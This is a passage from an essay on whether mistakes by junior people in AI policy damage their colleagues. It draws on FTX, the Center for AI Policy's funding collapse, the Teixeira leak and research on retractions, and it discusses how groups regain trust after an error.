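The fraud clearly caused the financial losses, but its effect on pandemic policy is much harder to establish. Congress had failed to approve the $30 billion before anyone knew about the fraud, and public interest in pandemics was already fading. In December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Senators had negotiated most of it earlier, but the subject's association with FTX did not make them abandon it.

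The case also offers little evidence about newcomers' discretion, because a chief executive committed the fraud and junior lobbyists could not have prevented it by being more careful about what they said in meetings. They could have noticed how much their work depended on one family's money, although few people turn down a generous donor for that reason.

Publicity helps explain why the damage spread so far. 80,000 Hours points out that few people notice when a low-profile project fails, while a strange or entertaining failure makes a better story, even if the entertaining details have nothing to do with the cause. Journalists also draw on earlier articles, so an old scandal can keep reappearing.

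### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy is a closer example for newcomers, because its founders had no political experience. According to Jason Green-Lowe, who became its executive director, the group began in June 2023 with four volunteers. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group said it would tell policymakers openly that it was worried about extinction.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published *Model Legislation* (2024), a draft bill for Congress that included permits for advanced AI, monitoring of computer hardware, new liability rules, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Neil Chilson attacked it in Reason magazine under the headline "The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI". The center's *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) called the article deeply misleading and said the bill exempted harmless systems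 such as weather forecasting models. But the headline had already presented one small group's draft as the plan of the whole effective altruism movement.

The group's funding collapsed in 2025. The year before, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, but now at least eight donors and funds turned the group down, including Open Philanthropy. Green-Lowe wrote that its reputation among funders "seems to have quietly plummeted". By May it had about $150,000 left and needed $1.6 million a year to keep its ten staff, and it soon closed. Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* reports that in the last normal week of work, one employee finished estimating what the draft bill would cost to implement.

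People who know the group disagree about why funders lost interest.

| Possible reason | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak results | Open Philanthropy told the group that it doubted its "political aptitudes" and lobbying record | The group reported 406 congressional meetings, and said three offices had accepted its edits to their bills |
| Staffing problems | It hired too quickly, some people didn't suit their jobs, and its co-founder Thomas Larsen left within a year | By 2025 its lobbying team had long experience of Congress |
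| Donors' fear of bad publicity | Politico had published its investigation of safety-focused funders in 2023 | Donors were still writing large cheques in 2024 |
| Reluctance to fund political work | Some funders said that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer | Open Philanthropy funded another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation |

There is little sign that the draft bill itself was decisive. Open Philanthropy praised the group's thinking on policy in the email rejecting its application. Larsen's departure may have mattered more, since early donors had known and trusted Larsen. But Green-Lowe never received a detailed explanation, and some funders said only that they had heard from third parties that the group was not a good use of money. Those third parties may have had good reasons to stay anonymous, but the group could not correct a mistake without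 being told what it was.

The group's discretion also made its work hard to judge. Green-Lowe would not name the three offices that had accepted its edits, because doing so would be "a serious breach of DC norms". Donors therefore had to take one of its main achievements on trust.

It is unclear whether any of this harmed other groups. Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage relationships with Congress and make things harder for future advocates. But ControlAI's many congressional briefings suggest that officials were still willing to meet people with a similar message. A former employee who asked people in the field about the group's failure found nobody who thought the group had done more harm than good.

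### Mistakes by junior people

The best-documented cases of junior people harming their colleagues come from outside AI policy. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting classified documents on the chat platform Discord. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force disciplined 15 other people, including a colonel who lost command, and took Teixeira's unit off its intelligence mission.

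Teixeira's leak set off these consequences, but it was not their only cause. The Air Force's inspector general found that some colleagues had seen Teixeira behaving suspiciously and had not fully reported it, so what happened to them was partly their own fault. Other members of the unit had done nothing wrong but still lost their usual work.

A careless post usually does less damage. In 2014 a communications director for Stephen Fincher, a Tennessee congressman, criticised President Obama's teenage daughters on Facebook. The post became national news and the aide resigned within days. It embarrassed the office, but there is no obvious sign that it made life harder for other congressional staff. Congress is so large and familiar that people can infer little about other staff from one aide's post.

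The best-known disputes in AI policy, such as those over Helen Toner's paper and the OpenAI dismissals of 2026, mostly involve people more senior than newcomers. The disputes over appointments to the American AI safety institute concerned candidates' associations rather than anyone's mistake.

### What the public record leaves out

Few public cases involve newcomers, but their harmful mistakes may go unreported. A reporter is much more likely to write about a billionaire's fraud than about a fellow who forwarded an email, and officials rarely announce that they have stopped inviting a think tank to meetings. No one records the many slips that had no consequences, either. Public cases therefore cannot show how often a mistake causes lasting harm.

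Mentors know about some of the missing cases, but others cannot easily check their stories. A mentor may have changed details to protect somebody, or may have heard the story third-hand. A mentor who blames a leak for the loss of all access to Congress may also leave out an election that replaced half the contacts there.

A newcomer can still ask the mentor whether the official gave the leak as the reason or the mentor guessed, whether the official also stopped meeting other groups, and how long the official stayed away. If the mentor doesn't know, the story may be a good reason to be careful with drafts, but it is weak evidence that one slip ruins a field.

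### Recovering from a mistake

The most encouraging evidence is about people who report their own errors. In the research that Clancy summarises, authors reported the problem themselves in about 22% of retractions, and their other papers had no detectable loss of citations. When somebody else reported it, the authors' other papers lost about 10% of their citations within a few years. Owning up may not explain the whole difference, because people who report themselves are more likely to have made an honest mistake.

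The example of Lee helps show why owning up might work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that careful groups own up to 80% of their leaks and careless groups to 20%. If the think tank tells Lee about the leak first, Lee's confidence that the think tank is careful falls from 80% to 62%, and about 10 clean contacts restore it. If Lee finds out some other way, confidence falls to 9%, and restoring it takes about 39 clean contacts.

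This is a strong argument for speaking up when Lee is likely to find out anyway. Even if Lee would never notice, the group should usually confess, because otherwise Lee would go on trusting it for a false reason.

Fixing the original problem does not always win back everyone who lost confidence. The Center for AI Policy hired people who had worked in Congress, and in April 2025 it rewrote its bill to rely more on private auditors and less on a new bureaucracy, which it hoped Republicans would prefer. By its own account, senior congressional staff were asking for its advice. But the funders still turned it down, and it could not survive without their support.

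Returning money has limits too. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $27 million, roughly what it had received from FTX in 2022. The settlement helped repay people who had lost money, but critics of effective altruism were still bringing up FTX in 2026.

Organisations can make recovery easier by distinguishing the person who made the mistake from the rest of the group. A think tank could tell Lee what went wrong, who will handle drafts from now on and what has changed, without publicly humiliating the analyst. Dismissing the analyst might reassure Lee more quickly, but dismissal makes more sense for someone who leaked on purpose or keeps making the same mistake.

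Someone who joins the think tank after the leak can offer Lee help that requires less trust, such as comments on a rule that is already public. This lets Lee get to know them at low risk and see whether they are competent and reliable. It doesn't show whether they can keep a secret, so Lee will eventually have to take a small risk and share something confidential again.
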